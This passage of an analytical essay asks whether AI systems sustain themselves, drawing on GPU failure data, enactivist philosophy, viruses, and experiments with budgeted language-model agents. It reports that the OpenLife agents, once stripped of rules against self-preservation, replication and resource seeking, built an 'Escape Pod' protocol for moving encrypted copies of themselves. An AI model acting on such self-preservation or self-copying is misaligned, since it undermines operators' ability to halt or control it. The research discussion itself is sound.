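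Most crashes of a model in service need no repair. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues recorded 18 weeks of failures in an NVIDIA cluster of 918 GPUs, which ran about 150 copies of various models. They counted 5,762 restarts, or about 46 a day. In 4,443 (77%), the records suggest the GPUs were still sound and only the program had failed. The records were unclear for the other 1,319. The cluster also had two episodes of hung GPUs and one memory error that required someone or something to reset the GPUs.

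Hardware causes more of the interruptions in large training runs. Salpekar and colleagues attribute to hardware 78% of 678 unexpected interruptions of a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory caused 155, and devices on the servers' internal connections caused 122. Another 61 were timeouts in communication between GPUs, 50 came from faulty GPU arithmetic and 48 from software bugs. Cooling caused only two.

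Meta reported the same 78% share in 2024 for its Llama 3 training run. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) notes that this run, on 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Smaller clusters fail less often mainly because they have fewer parts. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs, a similar rate per GPU.

Not every hardware fault needs a hardware repair, which makes these figures hard to compare. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures that end with a restart on the same machine from those that need "reset, repair, or replacement". It cites a set of 19 large training jobs in which restarts on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarts could resolve 73%.

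A memory error, for example, may crash a program and make a few blocks of memory unusable while the rest still works. Kim and colleagues' software can reconstruct all the data in those blocks from redundant data it keeps elsewhere, but the chip permanently loses that memory.

Software can also move work from a broken server to a spare one. The program then runs as it would after a repair, but this uses up spares that somebody else has to replace. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. If each failure permanently removed a machine and nobody replaced it, a cluster would shrink to 54–78% of its original size in a year. The model might keep running on the remaining machines for much longer, but a complete power cut would stop it as soon as any backup power ran out.

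People also have to diagnose faults that the automatic systems cannot. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions involving corrupted numbers to seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days. So outsiders supply a language model's electricity, its working parts, their replacements and some of the judgement about what needs replacing.

### The argument from self-maintenance

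Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, argue that a language model is not an autonomous agent. Their argument draws on conditions for agency that Barandiaran and others had proposed in 2009. It runs as follows:

1. An agent must be an individual, which means that it produces itself, or at least sustains itself, and thereby sets itself apart from its surroundings.
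2. A language model relies on people and tools outside it for its existence and maintenance, and works in surroundings that others have arranged.
3. The hardware does not supply the missing individuality, because its operations are "indifferent to the type of processing taking place", or to whether any takes place at all.
4. An agent's norms must come from what it needs in order to continue. A model is not precarious, and engineers set the goals of its training.
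5. An agent must be the source of its own dealings with the world, whereas a model responds to prompts.
6. A language model is therefore not an autonomous agent.

They qualify the fifth premise. A model's output becomes part of its next input, and when engineers add memory, planning and tools, this loop gives the model a larger share in directing what happens. They still hold that the model fails the first two conditions, individuality and norms of its own, and call it an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that can converse but has no purposes of its own.

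The first premise doesn't require metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that habits can also form a self-sustaining network, since what people do shapes the habits that guide their later actions. A model in ordinary use doesn't meet even this version of the premise, because a conversation doesn't change its weights. Nothing it does in one conversation makes it more or less likely to do the same thing in the next, unless another system saves the text or uses it for training.

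The third premise is true only in a limited sense. Heavy computation heats a chip, and Salpekar and colleagues suspect that particular workloads triggered some of the operating-system failures they saw. The hardware is still indifferent in the sense that matters for closure, because a GPU does not need the model's computation to keep working.

The hardware keeps working whichever program it runs, but this is due to how people use the machines, and it could change. Suppose engineers gave a program control of the pumps that cool its own chips. The chips would still execute any instruction, but a bad one could now stop the pumps and shut the chips down. General-purpose hardware can therefore depend on the particular program it runs to keep working. The argument depends more on the second premise, about who does the maintenance, than on the third.

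Barandiaran and Almendros themselves complicate the second premise by describing the human labour, energy and materials behind a language model as part of what constitutes it. If the technicians are part of the system, their work is not outside help, but the system that sustains itself is then much larger than the program that answers questions.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, gives a different reason, based on the design of computers. In a cell, the enzymes that read the genes are themselves made by reading genes, so the "software" helps to build the "hardware" that reads it. Computer engineers deliberately keep the two apart so that one machine can run many programs. Jaeger also argues that organisms keep building their own constraints, whereas outsiders fix an algorithm's instructions and computing environment in advance. He concludes that neither making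 models larger nor putting an algorithm in a robot will produce agency.

Training partly fits Jaeger's description of an organism, since the weights constrain a computation that produces new weights. But the rule for changing them, the training text and the machine all come from outside. Jaeger's point about the separation of software from hardware is harder to assess. Engineers can move software off a failing machine, so it depends less on any one machine than a cell does on its own body, though it still needs one to run on. The separation explains why programs don't normally maintain their hardware, but it doesn't show that they can't.

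Birhane and McGann (2024) argue in *Large Models of What?* that the risks a model lacks are partly social. They agree that it has no self-producing processes in danger of stopping, but add that people risk their relationships and standing when they speak, and have to deal with the tensions that each remark creates. Their main example is the vocabulary that people invent to get past automatic filters on social media, such as "unalive" for "dead". People go to this trouble because the conversation matters to them. On this view, a model that maintained its own hardware might still have nothing at stake in what it wrote.

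### Unrepeatable runs and electrical patterns

Some writers think these arguments overlook forms of precariousness or self-maintenance that computers already have. In the 2025 preprint *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues start from the fact that a model can give different answers to the same prompt even with its deliberate randomness turned off.

They trace this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant figures, for example, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because rounding removes each 4, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Thousands of calculations run in parallel and finish in varying order, and the network can amplify the tiny differences until the model produces a different word.

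Karelin and colleagues argue that this makes each run "mortal". Tom Froese, a co-author, had argued in 2017 that a reproducible digital agent may not be precarious, because someone can restart it without losing its identity. That argument no longer applies in the same way if a run of a language model can never be repeated exactly. Karelin and colleagues propose that unrepeatability gives computation a form of precariousness and may be necessary for a system to make sense of its world. They leave open whether current models are lifelike, and require that the randomness contribute constructively to the model's behaviour. A model would fail their test if engineers could remove the randomness without affecting that behaviour.

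Engineers can remove this variation between runs, at least on a small scale. Salpekar and colleagues ran training on single machines in a mode that gives identical results every time, in order to find servers that were corrupting numbers. Karelin and colleagues accept that such methods exist but say they are usually slower and may be impractical for the largest models. Neither paper shows whether a model run this way in service would behave worse.

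A more basic difficulty is that a process can be unrepeatable without being precarious. No one can repeat a particular sequence of dice throws at will, but the throws do not keep one another going. When an NVIDIA server crashes halfway through an answer, that exact run may be gone for good, but nothing in the run was helping to prevent the crash.

Schwitzgebel's *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025) responds to the claim that AI systems cannot be autopoietic. His main example is an imaginary robot that replaces its own parts, but he adds that a case could be made even for his desktop computer. It draws power to stay in working order, checks itself for errors, updates its software and keeps out viruses. It sometimes causes him to install new hardware, which it doesn't do itself.

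The last arrow, from the computer to its owner, is too common to show that the software is operationally closed, since a dripping tap also causes its owner to replace the washer. The computer's effect on its owner belongs on a map of what influences what, but the owner decides whether to keep the machine and could notice that it was broken without the software's help.

Schwitzgebel's other suggestion, that the system might be the computer's electrical configuration and the hardware its environment, is more promising. Fish don't maintain the sea, so a pattern of charges might not have to maintain its circuits. The pattern is fragile. The charge in a computer's main memory leaks away so quickly that circuits have to read and rewrite it many times a second, and the pattern vanishes soon after the power goes off.

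But the memory circuits do this rewriting, and they would preserve a random pattern just as well. They are constraints in Montévil and Mossio's sense, and the pattern does nothing to maintain them. The pattern is not autopoietic either, because it produces no material components, but it could still be operationally closed if some of the activities within it kept others going.

### Two programs that restart each other

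For example, suppose two programs run on one server and monitor each other. When one crashes, the other restarts it from a copy on the disk. Each crashes on average once every 10 days, at random and independently of the other, and a restart takes a minute on average. If both are down at once, neither can restart the other.

Let λ be the crash rate of each program, 0.1 per day, and μ the restart rate, 1,440 per day. Let T₂ be the average time until both are down, starting with both running, and T₁ the average time starting with only one running. With two programs running, the first crash comes after 1/(2λ) days on average, so

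T₂ = 1/(2λ) + T₁.

With one running, the next event is either its own crash or the return of the other program. It comes after 1/(λ + μ) days on average, and it is a successful restart with probability μ/(λ + μ). Therefore

T₁ = 1/(λ + μ) + [μ/(λ + μ)] × T₂.

Solving the two equations gives

T₂ = (3λ + μ)/(2λ²) = (0.3 + 1,440)/0.02 = 72,015 days,

or about 197 years. The time is so long because the second program has to crash during the minute in which the first is restarting, and the chance of that is only about 1 in 14,400 each time.

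If the programs stopped restarting each other, both would be down after 15 days on average, even if the server, power and cooling kept working. Their continued running is therefore precarious. It is also closed over periods much longer than 10 days, such as a year, because each program needs the other to restart it after crashes. Over an hour, either program would probably keep running without the other.

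Now suppose the server itself breaks down once every three years on average. Each breakdown stops both programs, so the average time until both stop together falls from 197 years to just under three. Adding a third program to the same server would barely increase that time. The two programs could run on separate servers and move to spares when one broke, but neither program makes servers, so this would work only until the spares ran out. Closure and precariousness can therefore hold for software faults but not for hardware faults.

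NVIDIA's system comes close to this arrangement. Two copies of the serving program share one set of weights on the same GPUs, and one handles requests while the other waits. If the first crashes, the second takes over in under seven seconds, and a replacement becomes the new standby. But the two copies don't restart each other, because separate software prepares the replacement. If a fault makes the contents of the GPUs unreliable, neither copy can continue, and the system has to rebuild the model from a saved copy on healthy hardware.

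Real programs are also less independent than those in the illustration, since the same bug may crash both. A program that crashes every time it starts will not recover however often its partner restarts it. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) found that about 28% of serious incidents at a large provider needed a hotfix, an urgent software correction. Two programs that could only restart each other would be operationally closed with respect to temporary faults, but would still need outsiders to correct lasting ones.

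*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a test that covers some of these lasting problems. A system has "maintenance closure" if it keeps a set share of its original performance for a set number of days, without human patches, while its software environment changes. At the first level that requires this, the system must keep 80% for seven days. The paper lists changes to user interfaces and software libraries but does not mention broken hardware, so a program could pass while technicians replaced its disks.

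## Software agents that must earn their running costs

A program that cannot replace a broken server might still pay someone else to do it. If its work earned the money for its power and repairs, its computation would help sustain its hardware, unlike that of an ordinary language model. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea by giving six language-model agents a limited budget and letting them run on the open internet for about twelve weeks. An agent here is a language model that other software calls repeatedly, with access to tools such as files, email and web services.

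### Six agents and $600

The agents had no assigned task and were supposed to keep themselves going. Five of the six ran on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the sixth ran on a model on a local machine. The models retain nothing between sessions. A timer starts each session, and the software gives the agent text files containing its memories, rules of conduct and a description of itself. The agent revises these files as it works, and the next session starts from the revised versions.

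Each call to the model reduces the agent's balance, and Masumori and colleagues treat a balance of zero as the agent's death. The first agent, sami, started on 27 March 2026. According to *$600 to Live* by sami openlife, which the agent posted two days later, its creator announced on the third day that the agent had $600 in total, meant to last thirty days, after which it would have to earn its living or die. A timer at first woke the agent every five minutes. One night it woke more than 40 times and spent $0.85 of that day's $1 budget on noting that it was going back to sleep. The creator fixed this by lengthening the interval.

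The starting balance of $600 ran out before any agent had earned enough to keep running. From 9 May the team kept the agents going with a basic income of $15 a day. Around day 79, sami compiled 20 of its essays into a short book, and on day 85 a stranger bought it for $5. Masumori and colleagues call this the first income an agent earned outside any task they had assigned.

The agent's blog gives a slightly different account. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* by samiopenlife reports that a client paid $50 for a bot in the second week. It also puts the daily budget at $30, so the blog's figures are not reliable. According to a later post, *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells*, the essay collections had sold eleven copies by 12 August and brought in $55. That covers less than four days at $15 a day.

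According to Masumori and colleagues, the agents failed both because they were inadequately equipped for sustained, self-directed work and because websites exclude them with phone verification and tests for human users. They also observed that a model that is good at solving the problems it is given is much worse at finding problems it could solve to keep itself running.

Newer models have also failed to cover their costs. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a trial by the research group Andon Labs in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and no human help, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Few human businesses make a profit in their first 77 hours either, so the trial is weak evidence of what agents could earn in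 a year.

### What the operators supplied and changed

People created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested. A seventh agent, kei, altered code under human supervision. For the fourth volume of essays, samiopenlife credits Masumori with setting up the files, payment processing and storefront. The agents also depended on a data centre, with its chips, power, cooling and technicians, which they did nothing to maintain.

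OpenLife runs on OpenClaw, a widely available agent program whose standard instructions describe a personal assistant and forbid it to pursue self-preservation, replication or resources. In late April the researchers removed these instructions and told the agents they were "artificial life, living in the real world". After that, the agents started much more activity on their own.

Masumori and colleagues think the new wording plausibly caused much of the rise. They cannot be sure, because they added processes, sensors and tools during the run, the agents could find out about the project online, and no comparison group kept the old instructions. They present the run as a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment.

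These confounds seriously weaken any claim that language models spontaneously try to survive. They matter less for closure, which depends on what stops when the money runs out, regardless of the agent's instructions. The team describes parts of the design as partial steps towards closure but claims "neither closure nor autopoiesis".

OpenLife does contain one loop that an ordinary chatbot lacks, in which an agent's conduct changes the files that guide its later conduct. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that habits can form a self-sustaining network. The agents' self-directed writing became easier to tell apart between early April and mid-May, as one would expect if each was developing its own habits. However, an agent would run without this loop. If it stopped revising its files, the timer would still start the next session, and the old files would still be on the disk.

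The agents also worked on a protocol for rescuing one another, which they call Escape Pod. The group would first agree that an agent's host machine had failed, and an encrypted copy of the agent could then move to another machine. This resembles the two programs that restart each other and has the same limit, because somebody else has to provide the new machine.

### Whether a budget makes a process precarious

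If an agent earned enough to pay for its calls, the calls would produce essays, the essays would bring in money, and the money would pay for more calls. If the sales stopped and nobody stepped in, the calls would stop too. These processes would be closed and precarious by Di Paolo and Thompson's definition, like the imaginary Turing machine that computes where to find its fuel. The agent's behaviour could affect whether it continued, since it could wake less often or write something that more people wanted. OpenLife's agents saved, waited and changed their plans as their budgets fell.

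In the actual run, sales did not fund the agents' calls. Before 9 May the agents were spending a fixed sum. The calls would stop when it ran out, but nothing the agents did was keeping them going, so the calls were not precarious in the required sense. After 9 May the basic income kept the calls going without any sales, much as the electric pump supplies oxygen to the fish once the pond plants have gone.

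Even if an agent earned its running costs, one could object that its operators chose the rule that stops it when its money runs out, and that they can suspend that rule. When the balance reaches zero, the server still has power and the agent's files are intact, whereas a starving animal loses tissue and food may come too late to save it. *What I'm Selling and Why It Costs Five Dollars*, by samiopenlife, describes an agent that had a daily spending cap by day 84. It stopped when the money ran out and started again at seven the next morning, Tokyo time.

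The possibility of restarting does not settle the question, because a dry seed can also stop growing and start again. It also matters little that somebody chose the rule, because Di Paolo and Thompson ask what would happen to a process without its network, and the answer depends partly on other people's decisions. An agent's calls could be precarious if its operators really would leave it switched off, but not if they would top up its balance, as OpenLife's operators did.

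A more telling difference from hunger is that a budget needs working software to enforce it, while an animal can starve without any mechanism having to keep working. Di Paolo and Thompson make a similar point about simulated cells, whose decay is a function that something else has to maintain. If the program that counts OpenLife's money stopped subtracting, the agents could make calls without being charged until the team's own money ran out.

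An agent that pays its own bills would avoid this problem. In February 2026, the cryptocurrency publication Bankless described Automaton, an agent template that uses money in a digital wallet to buy the computing it runs on. It cuts its activity when the balance is low, and its loop stops when the wallet is empty. If its payments fail, it should lose its computing. The supplier charges because it wants the money, whereas OpenLife's researchers set a budget to give the agents something to lose.

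### How far the comparison with wages goes

The fact that operators set the terms in OpenLife does not by itself show that the agents have no stakes. People also depend on money under rules that others made, and they still have something at stake. An employer can dismiss them, a landlord can evict them and a government can pay them a basic income.

The comparison with a person who works for wages fails if we remove the rules about money. The person would still have to eat, because a body without food breaks down its own tissue. Wages matter because they buy something the body needs anyway. If the OpenLife team deleted the budget rule, its agents would have nothing left to obtain. Their calls would still use electricity and wear out chips, but the team would pay for that. The budget passes one of the team's expenses on to the agent, and the team can take that expense back at any time.

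Another difference is that a person uses money to buy food, which their body turns into muscle, blood and skin, while an agent uses it to buy API calls, and people maintain the machines it runs on.

The price of a call includes a share of the technicians' wages and of the next generation of chips, so a paying agent helps fund its own repair, much as a worker pays a dentist. But the agent's $15 a day is not an enabling condition for the technicians' work, because they would keep the data centre running for its other customers anyway. By contrast, a worker's body depends on the worker eating, since other people's meals can't sustain it.

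### A program that pays people to run it

Four years before OpenLife, three members of the same team tried to put the rule beyond their own control. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024; originally written in 2022) describes a program on Ethereum, a network of computers that keep a shared record and run programs for a fee in a currency called Ether. The program is a smart contract, which means it is stored in that record and can hold Ether of its own.

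The contract draws a branching picture from a short inherited code, its genome, and sells digital certificates linked to the picture. Once it has saved enough Ether, it copies itself with random changes to the genome. Contracts whose pictures fetch high prices can make more copies, so buyers' tastes act as natural selection.

An Ethereum contract cannot start a transaction, so someone outside has to call it. The contract therefore pays the caller more than the transaction fee. The caller chooses when the contract runs, but the contract's code determines what it does. The payment helps keep the program active, because without it people would have little reason to call the contract.

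The team ran the system on a test network and counted 225 agents. Ether on a test network has no market value, so the trial showed that the mechanism works but did not show that anyone would pay real money for the pictures.

A contract without Ether can no longer pay to act or copy itself, but it stays in the shared record, and a new buyer could provide the money to start it again. The network sets the fee for running a program, while the designers decided that the contract would spend its savings on copies. They say they no longer control the contract after releasing it and deal with it "on equal footing", as any other supplier of services would. OpenLife's operators, by contrast, can halt any agent.

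The stake is harder to cancel because the designers have lost control, but the contract still plays no part in its own upkeep. The owners of Ethereum's computers run them for rewards that the network pays, and would do so even if the contract never sold a picture. The agents do not maintain their own instructions either. To save on fees, each one stores little more than its genome and uses the functions of a single shared contract.

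### A simulated body that wears out

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, give their agent a simulated body instead of money. They aim to answer Birhane and McGann's objection that a language model risks nothing when it speaks. One of the paper's requirements is "synthetic precariousness", which means that a system must regulate the conditions for its own continued organization, integrity or capacity. Those conditions must be able to fail, the system's actions must partly determine whether they do, and changes in its prospects must affect its later behaviour.

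Their agent starts with 350 points of health, which can only fall. In each encounter a simulated partner makes a request. The agent can stay silent, refuse but appeal for protection, answer and appeal for protection, or answer and ask for protection in return. Unless the partner agrees to protect it, four ageing events follow. Ignoring small random variations, an event with base damage *b* at health *h* removes

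*b* × (2 − *h*/350)

points. Each ageing event has a base damage of 1, so it costs one point at full health and nearly two when the agent is close to death. Answering has a base damage of 1.75, and a partner's protection prevents the four ageing events. Near full health, answering therefore costs less than silence on average if the chance of protection is above 1.75/4, or about 44%.

These numbers also determine how long an agent lives if it stays silent and gets no protection. Each ageing event multiplies the factor in brackets by 1 + 1/350. The factor starts at 1, and health reaches zero when it reaches 2, which takes ln 2 / ln(1 + 1/350) ≈ 243 events. At four events per encounter, the agent dies during its 61st encounter.

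The agent learns which replies win protection from which partners. To find out what mortality adds, Chen and Chen took 400 agents that had already learned this and kept running each one under three conditions. In the first, damage accumulated until the agent died. In the second, the agent suffered damage but got its health back before the next encounter. In the third, its health never changed. The agent worked for an external score in both the second and third conditions.

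A well-chosen answer raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points in all three conditions, but this helped the agent in later encounters only when damage accumulated. In that condition, agents that used what they had learned about partners and phrasing survived about one encounter longer, out of a maximum of 40, than agents that ignored these differences. The design ruled out this effect in the other two conditions, because an agent that gets its health back cannot carry an injury forward.

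Chen and Chen conclude that agency requires lasting consequences, and that labelling a variable "damage" or "death" does not create it. This requirement is useful, and OpenLife may not meet it because of its daily reset. But in Chen and Chen's own experiment, consequences last only within each simulated life. They continued every agent from a saved copy, so an agent that died under one condition was still running under another.

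When the agent's health reaches zero, it loses its remaining encounters, but the computer keeps working. The programmers set the conditions for this loss when they chose the 350 health points, the damage formula and the rule against recovery. Chen and Chen do not claim otherwise. They describe organizational closure, and norms that come from a system's own organization, as a different and stronger goal.

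### Imposed and intrinsic stakes

An agent may judge its own performance by a standard that someone else set. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, use this distinction to assess reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program evaluates its own behaviour over time, but a programmer defines the reward. They think no AI system yet has full autonomy in the enactive sense, which requires the standard to arise from the system's own organization. They leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, and suggest battery charge, hardware integrity and learned competence as candidates.

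*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) sets a weaker condition, under which battery charge or damage can give an agent stakes of its own if these variables help control its behaviour. Describing shutdown as bad is not enough, because a language model can do that for a character in a story. Chen and Chen's agent meets the condition, since its health is a factor in every choice. OpenLife's agents arguably meet it too, because the budget limits their calls and they adjust to it. Their essays about dying are much weaker evidence, because the researchers had told them they were alive.

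Enactivists want more than a software agent that must earn its running costs. Their demand can seem unfair, since no organism chose its own needs. Breeders have produced dairy cows that give so much milk that they suffer if nobody milks them. People imposed that need, but it is now a fact about the cow's body. A farmer can relieve it by milking the cow but cannot abolish it by changing a rule, whereas an operator could abolish a software agent's need to earn money that way.

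So where a need comes from matters less than what keeps it in force. Chen and Chen could make their agent immortal by editing a line of code, and the OpenLife team could do the same by ignoring the balance. The makers of the Ethereum contract and of Automaton cannot waive the fees, but whoever runs the computers could. The computers would still use electricity and wear out. Their need for power and repair is as real as the cow's need, but it belongs to the hardware, and these programs share it only while someone makes them pay.

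## Viruses

A virus, like a program, depends on machinery it does not maintain. The machinery belongs to a living cell, and biologists have argued for about a century over whether something so dependent is alive. They disagree partly because "virus" can mean either the particle that travels between cells or the infected cell.

### One cycle of infection

T4 is a virus that infects the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Its particle, or virion, has a protein tail and a protein head packed with DNA. Outside a cell, it does almost nothing. In *Manipulation of cellular syntheses and the nature of viruses*, Forterre (2011) notes that virions have no active metabolism and cannot produce energy, and that some can form crystals.

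When the tail sticks to a bacterium, it contracts and pushes the DNA inside, leaving the protein shell on the surface. The bacterium's enzymes copy the viral genes into messenger RNA, and its ribosomes translate the RNA into viral proteins. Some of these proteins break up the bacterium's chromosome, so the only DNA left in the cell is viral. Others copy the viral DNA or alter the cell's membrane.

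New heads and tails form separately on the inside of the membrane. The empty heads move towards the middle of the cell, fill with DNA and then join the tails, which are still attached to the membrane. About half an hour after infection, viral proteins break down the cell wall and the cell bursts, releasing a hundred or more virions.

T4's genes specify the proteins of the virus particle, the enzyme that copies its DNA, and the enzymes that destroy the bacterium's chromosome and cell wall. The bacterium supplies working parts, including ribosomes and the enzyme that makes messenger RNA, as well as most of the raw material and the reactions that provide energy.

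Tobacco mosaic virus is even simpler. Koonin, Dolja and colleagues (2021) list only four proteins for it in *Viruses Defined by the Position of the Virosphere within the Replicator Space*. Two are shorter and longer versions of the protein that copies the virus's genome, a third forms the coat, and a fourth helps the virus spread between plant cells. The genome is a strand of RNA that the plant's ribosomes can read directly.

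### Giant viruses

Some viruses have many more genes. Mimivirus, which infects amoebae, has genes for about 1,000 proteins, and according to Forterre its genome is more than twice the size of a small bacterium's. Many giant viruses have genes for some of the enzymes that attach amino acids to the small RNAs that carry them to the ribosome, according to Inference's *Giant viruses and the tree of life*. Giant viruses still cannot make proteins without infecting a cell.

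Tupanviruses, relatives of Mimivirus, come closest to encoding their own translation system. Koonin and colleagues report that these viruses have a nearly complete set of translation genes but no ribosome. Many viruses of bacteria and other simple cells have genes for some ribosomal proteins, but no known virus has genes for the RNA that forms the ribosome's core. Koonin and colleagues don't rule out that someone will find a virus with genes for a whole ribosome.

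Giant viruses also complicate the claim that viruses have no metabolism. One has genes for enzymes of the Krebs cycle, which cells use to get energy from food. Pandoravirus particles can maintain a difference in proton concentration across their membranes, and cells use such differences as a source of energy. *Organization and evolution of the virosphere and the replicator space* (Krupovic and Koonin, 2026) still describes viruses as symbionts that replicate only within host cells. Extra genes reduce the number of parts the host supplies, but viruses have no ribosomes, so they cannot replace any of their proteins without a host.

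### The dispute over whether viruses are alive

In 2009 the biologists David Moreira and Purificación López-García gave ten reasons for leaving viruses out of the tree of life. According to *A Place for Viruses on the Tree of Life*, the first was that viruses are not alive. They argued that viruses don't meet a definition of life based on self-maintenance, because viruses have no energy or carbon metabolism of their own, or one based on replication and evolution, because cells replicate them. They also describe viruses as strict molecular parasites of cells in *Viruses in Biology* (López-García and Moreira, 2012).

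To illustrate the point, they imagined a lifeless planet with the right conditions for life. If someone seeded it with every known virus, the particles would decay, whereas some bacteria would probably survive and spread. But cows would die there too, since they would have no plants to eat. The example is more useful for showing what each lacks. A cow would lack food but would go on using its own ribosomes and enzymes until it starved, whereas a virus could not start because it lacks the working parts.

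*Reasons to include viruses in the tree of life*, a published reply, accepts that one might call viruses molecular parasites but insists that they are alive. *A Place for Viruses on the Tree of Life* asks whether the first reason for excluding them, that they are not alive, is true or even matters, given that nobody has a definition that covers all life. *Eukaryogenesis* points out that Mimivirus and the bacterium *Rickettsia bellii* can replicate inside the same species of amoeba and have genomes of similar size, yet biologists call only the bacterium alive. The bacterium has its own ribosomes, which is a reason for the distinction, but neither dependence on a host nor genome size can justify it.

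Forterre thinks the argument starts from the wrong object, the virion, or virus particle. He cites the virologist Jean-Michel Claverie, who compared mistaking the virion for the virus to looking at a sperm cell and calling it a human. Claverie proposed that the virus is instead the virus factory, a compartment in which Mimivirus builds its particles inside the amoeba. Forterre replies that this cannot be the general answer, because researchers have not found such compartments in bacteria infected with T4. He and David Prangishvili proposed the whole infected cell instead, which Forterre named the "virocell".

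Forterre's best example is T4. Once the bacterial chromosome is gone, viral genes direct all the cell's syntheses, and he finds it difficult to call the infected cell a bacterium. He applies this to the oceans, where viruses infect an estimated 20% of the bacteria that feed on organic matter. In his view, these infected cells are living viruses and only the other 80% are bacteria. *Viral infection in the ocean* adds some chemical evidence that infection produces something new, since infected cells can make unusual lipids that the viral cycle needs.

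Moreira and López-García had already objected that, under Claverie's proposal, one organism would be made of parts of another, as if a tapeworm were the worm plus the person it lives in. The objection also applies to the virocell. It is strong for tobacco mosaic virus, whose host cell keeps its genome, but weaker for T4, which destroys its host's chromosome. A person with a tapeworm is still a person, but once the chromosome is gone, it is hard to say what bacterium the ribosomes belong to.

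When a viral genome stays dormant in a cell whose own genome still works, Forterre says that two organisms share the cell. He also concedes that virocells cannot exist without ordinary cells, although ordinary cells can exist without them. His later paper *To be or not to be alive* suggests calling any biological entity alive if it actively takes part in the process of life. This would include viruses, but it would no longer separate things that maintain themselves from things that only contribute to that process.

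In *Are viruses alive?* (2016), Koonin and Starokadomskyy set the title question aside because they argue that the answer depends entirely on a definition of life, and that any such definition is arbitrary. They place viruses among replicators, which range from completely selfish to fully cooperative. Viruses that always burst their hosts are at the selfish end, and those that can lie dormant are nearer the middle. Koonin and colleagues contrast replicators, which usually need only to have their genomes copied, with "reproducers" such as cells, which pass on a continuous physical organization when they divide.

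Koonin told Salon (2022) that viruses are not alive if life is defined as requiring both a genome and a metabolic network.

Neither replacing the word "alive" nor placing a system on the scale from selfish to cooperative settles whether its parts sustain one another, though replacing the word may well make the biology clearer. A dormant virus that doesn't harm its host, for example, may be fairly cooperative and still contribute nothing to the cell's upkeep.

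On López-Díaz and Gershenson's organizational account, a virus on its own lacks closure because it does not regenerate the parts that do its work. *Viruses in astrobiology* reaches a similar conclusion from NASA's definition of life, which requires a self-sustaining system, because viruses cannot use outside matter and energy to build internal order as cells do. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, says that bacteria, unlike viruses, can process energy. Forterre would reply that all three describe the virion, the virus particle outside a cell. Inside a cell, viral genes help turn matter and energy into ordered structures, though they use the cell's equipment to do so.

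### The same questions for the particle and the infected cell

A virion, the virus particle outside a cell, is not a candidate for operational closure, apart from unusual cases such as the pandoravirus membrane. Hardly any processes take place in it, so there is no network of processes that enable one another, and nothing that would run down if such a network stopped. It can persist for a while without outside supply, but only in the way a stone does. The coat protects the genome, but the genome does nothing to renew the coat until it enters a cell.

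One loop of processes in an infected cell is entirely viral. In a cell infected with tobacco mosaic virus, ribosomes read the viral RNA and make the enzyme that copies it. The enzyme makes more viral RNA, which the ribosomes can also read. Without the enzyme, copying stops. Ribosomes can still read the existing RNA until it decays, and then production of the enzyme stops too.

Making the enzyme and copying the RNA are closed under Di Paolo and Thompson's definition. They are also precarious over any period longer than the RNA and the enzyme last, because the plant's ribosomes and energy would not produce the enzyme without viral RNA to translate. The RNA and the enzyme also seem to meet Montévil and Mossio's definition, because both are constraints and each guides the production of the other. That definition permits outside constraints such as the ribosomes.

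A virus with only four proteins can form an operationally closed loop even though its host supplies the ribosomes, the energy and nearly everything else. Heavy dependence on someone else's machinery is therefore not enough to rule out closure for software.

The plant cell's processes enable the viral ones, but the viral ones do nothing to maintain the cell, so the loop does not make the virus and the cell into one closed system. Brown and Vittadello's classification shows this one-way arrangement of two cycles. Unlike a cell, the viral loop has no boundary around its own activity, because its coat encloses only copies that have stopped taking part in the loop.

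The answers change again if the system is the whole cell infected with T4. Its membrane and energy supply still support each other, and the ribosomes are now inside the system, which takes in only food and oxygen. But the cell lost the genes for making ribosomes when T4 destroyed its chromosome, so it cannot replace the ones it wears out, like a computer cluster with no more spare parts on order. This makes no difference in the half hour before the cell bursts, because ribosomes last longer than that. Even if the cell did not burst, it would eventually stop working.

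The particle is not closed, the viral loop is closed but uses the host's ribosomes, and the T4-infected cell has its own ribosomes but can no longer renew them. The virologist Macfarlane Burnet avoided choosing among such candidates. *Are Viruses Taxonomic Units?* reports that he called a virus something like "a stream of biological pattern", which inert particles carry from cell to cell.

Closure alone would not give any of these a point of view, because Di Paolo and Thompson also require self-regulation. A dormant infection may come closest to self-regulation. Forterre notes that stress usually makes the virus start to multiply and kill the cell. This switch lets viral genes leave a host that may be about to die, but it preserves the viral lineage, not the cell.

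### Stored weights and virions

A chart near the end of López-Díaz and Gershenson's *A Matter of Time* rates nine kinds of system, including viruses and language models, on four conditions. Material openness is the exchange of matter and energy with the surroundings. Efficient closure means the system produces and maintains the parts that do its work. Intrinsic finality means those parts serve the system's own continuation rather than a purpose someone else has given it. Formal openness concerns whether new patterns or codes can change what the system can do. Four of the nine rows follow.

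| System | Material openness | Efficient closure | Intrinsic finality | Formal openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus or prion in isolation | Partial | Not satisfied | Partial | Not satisfied |
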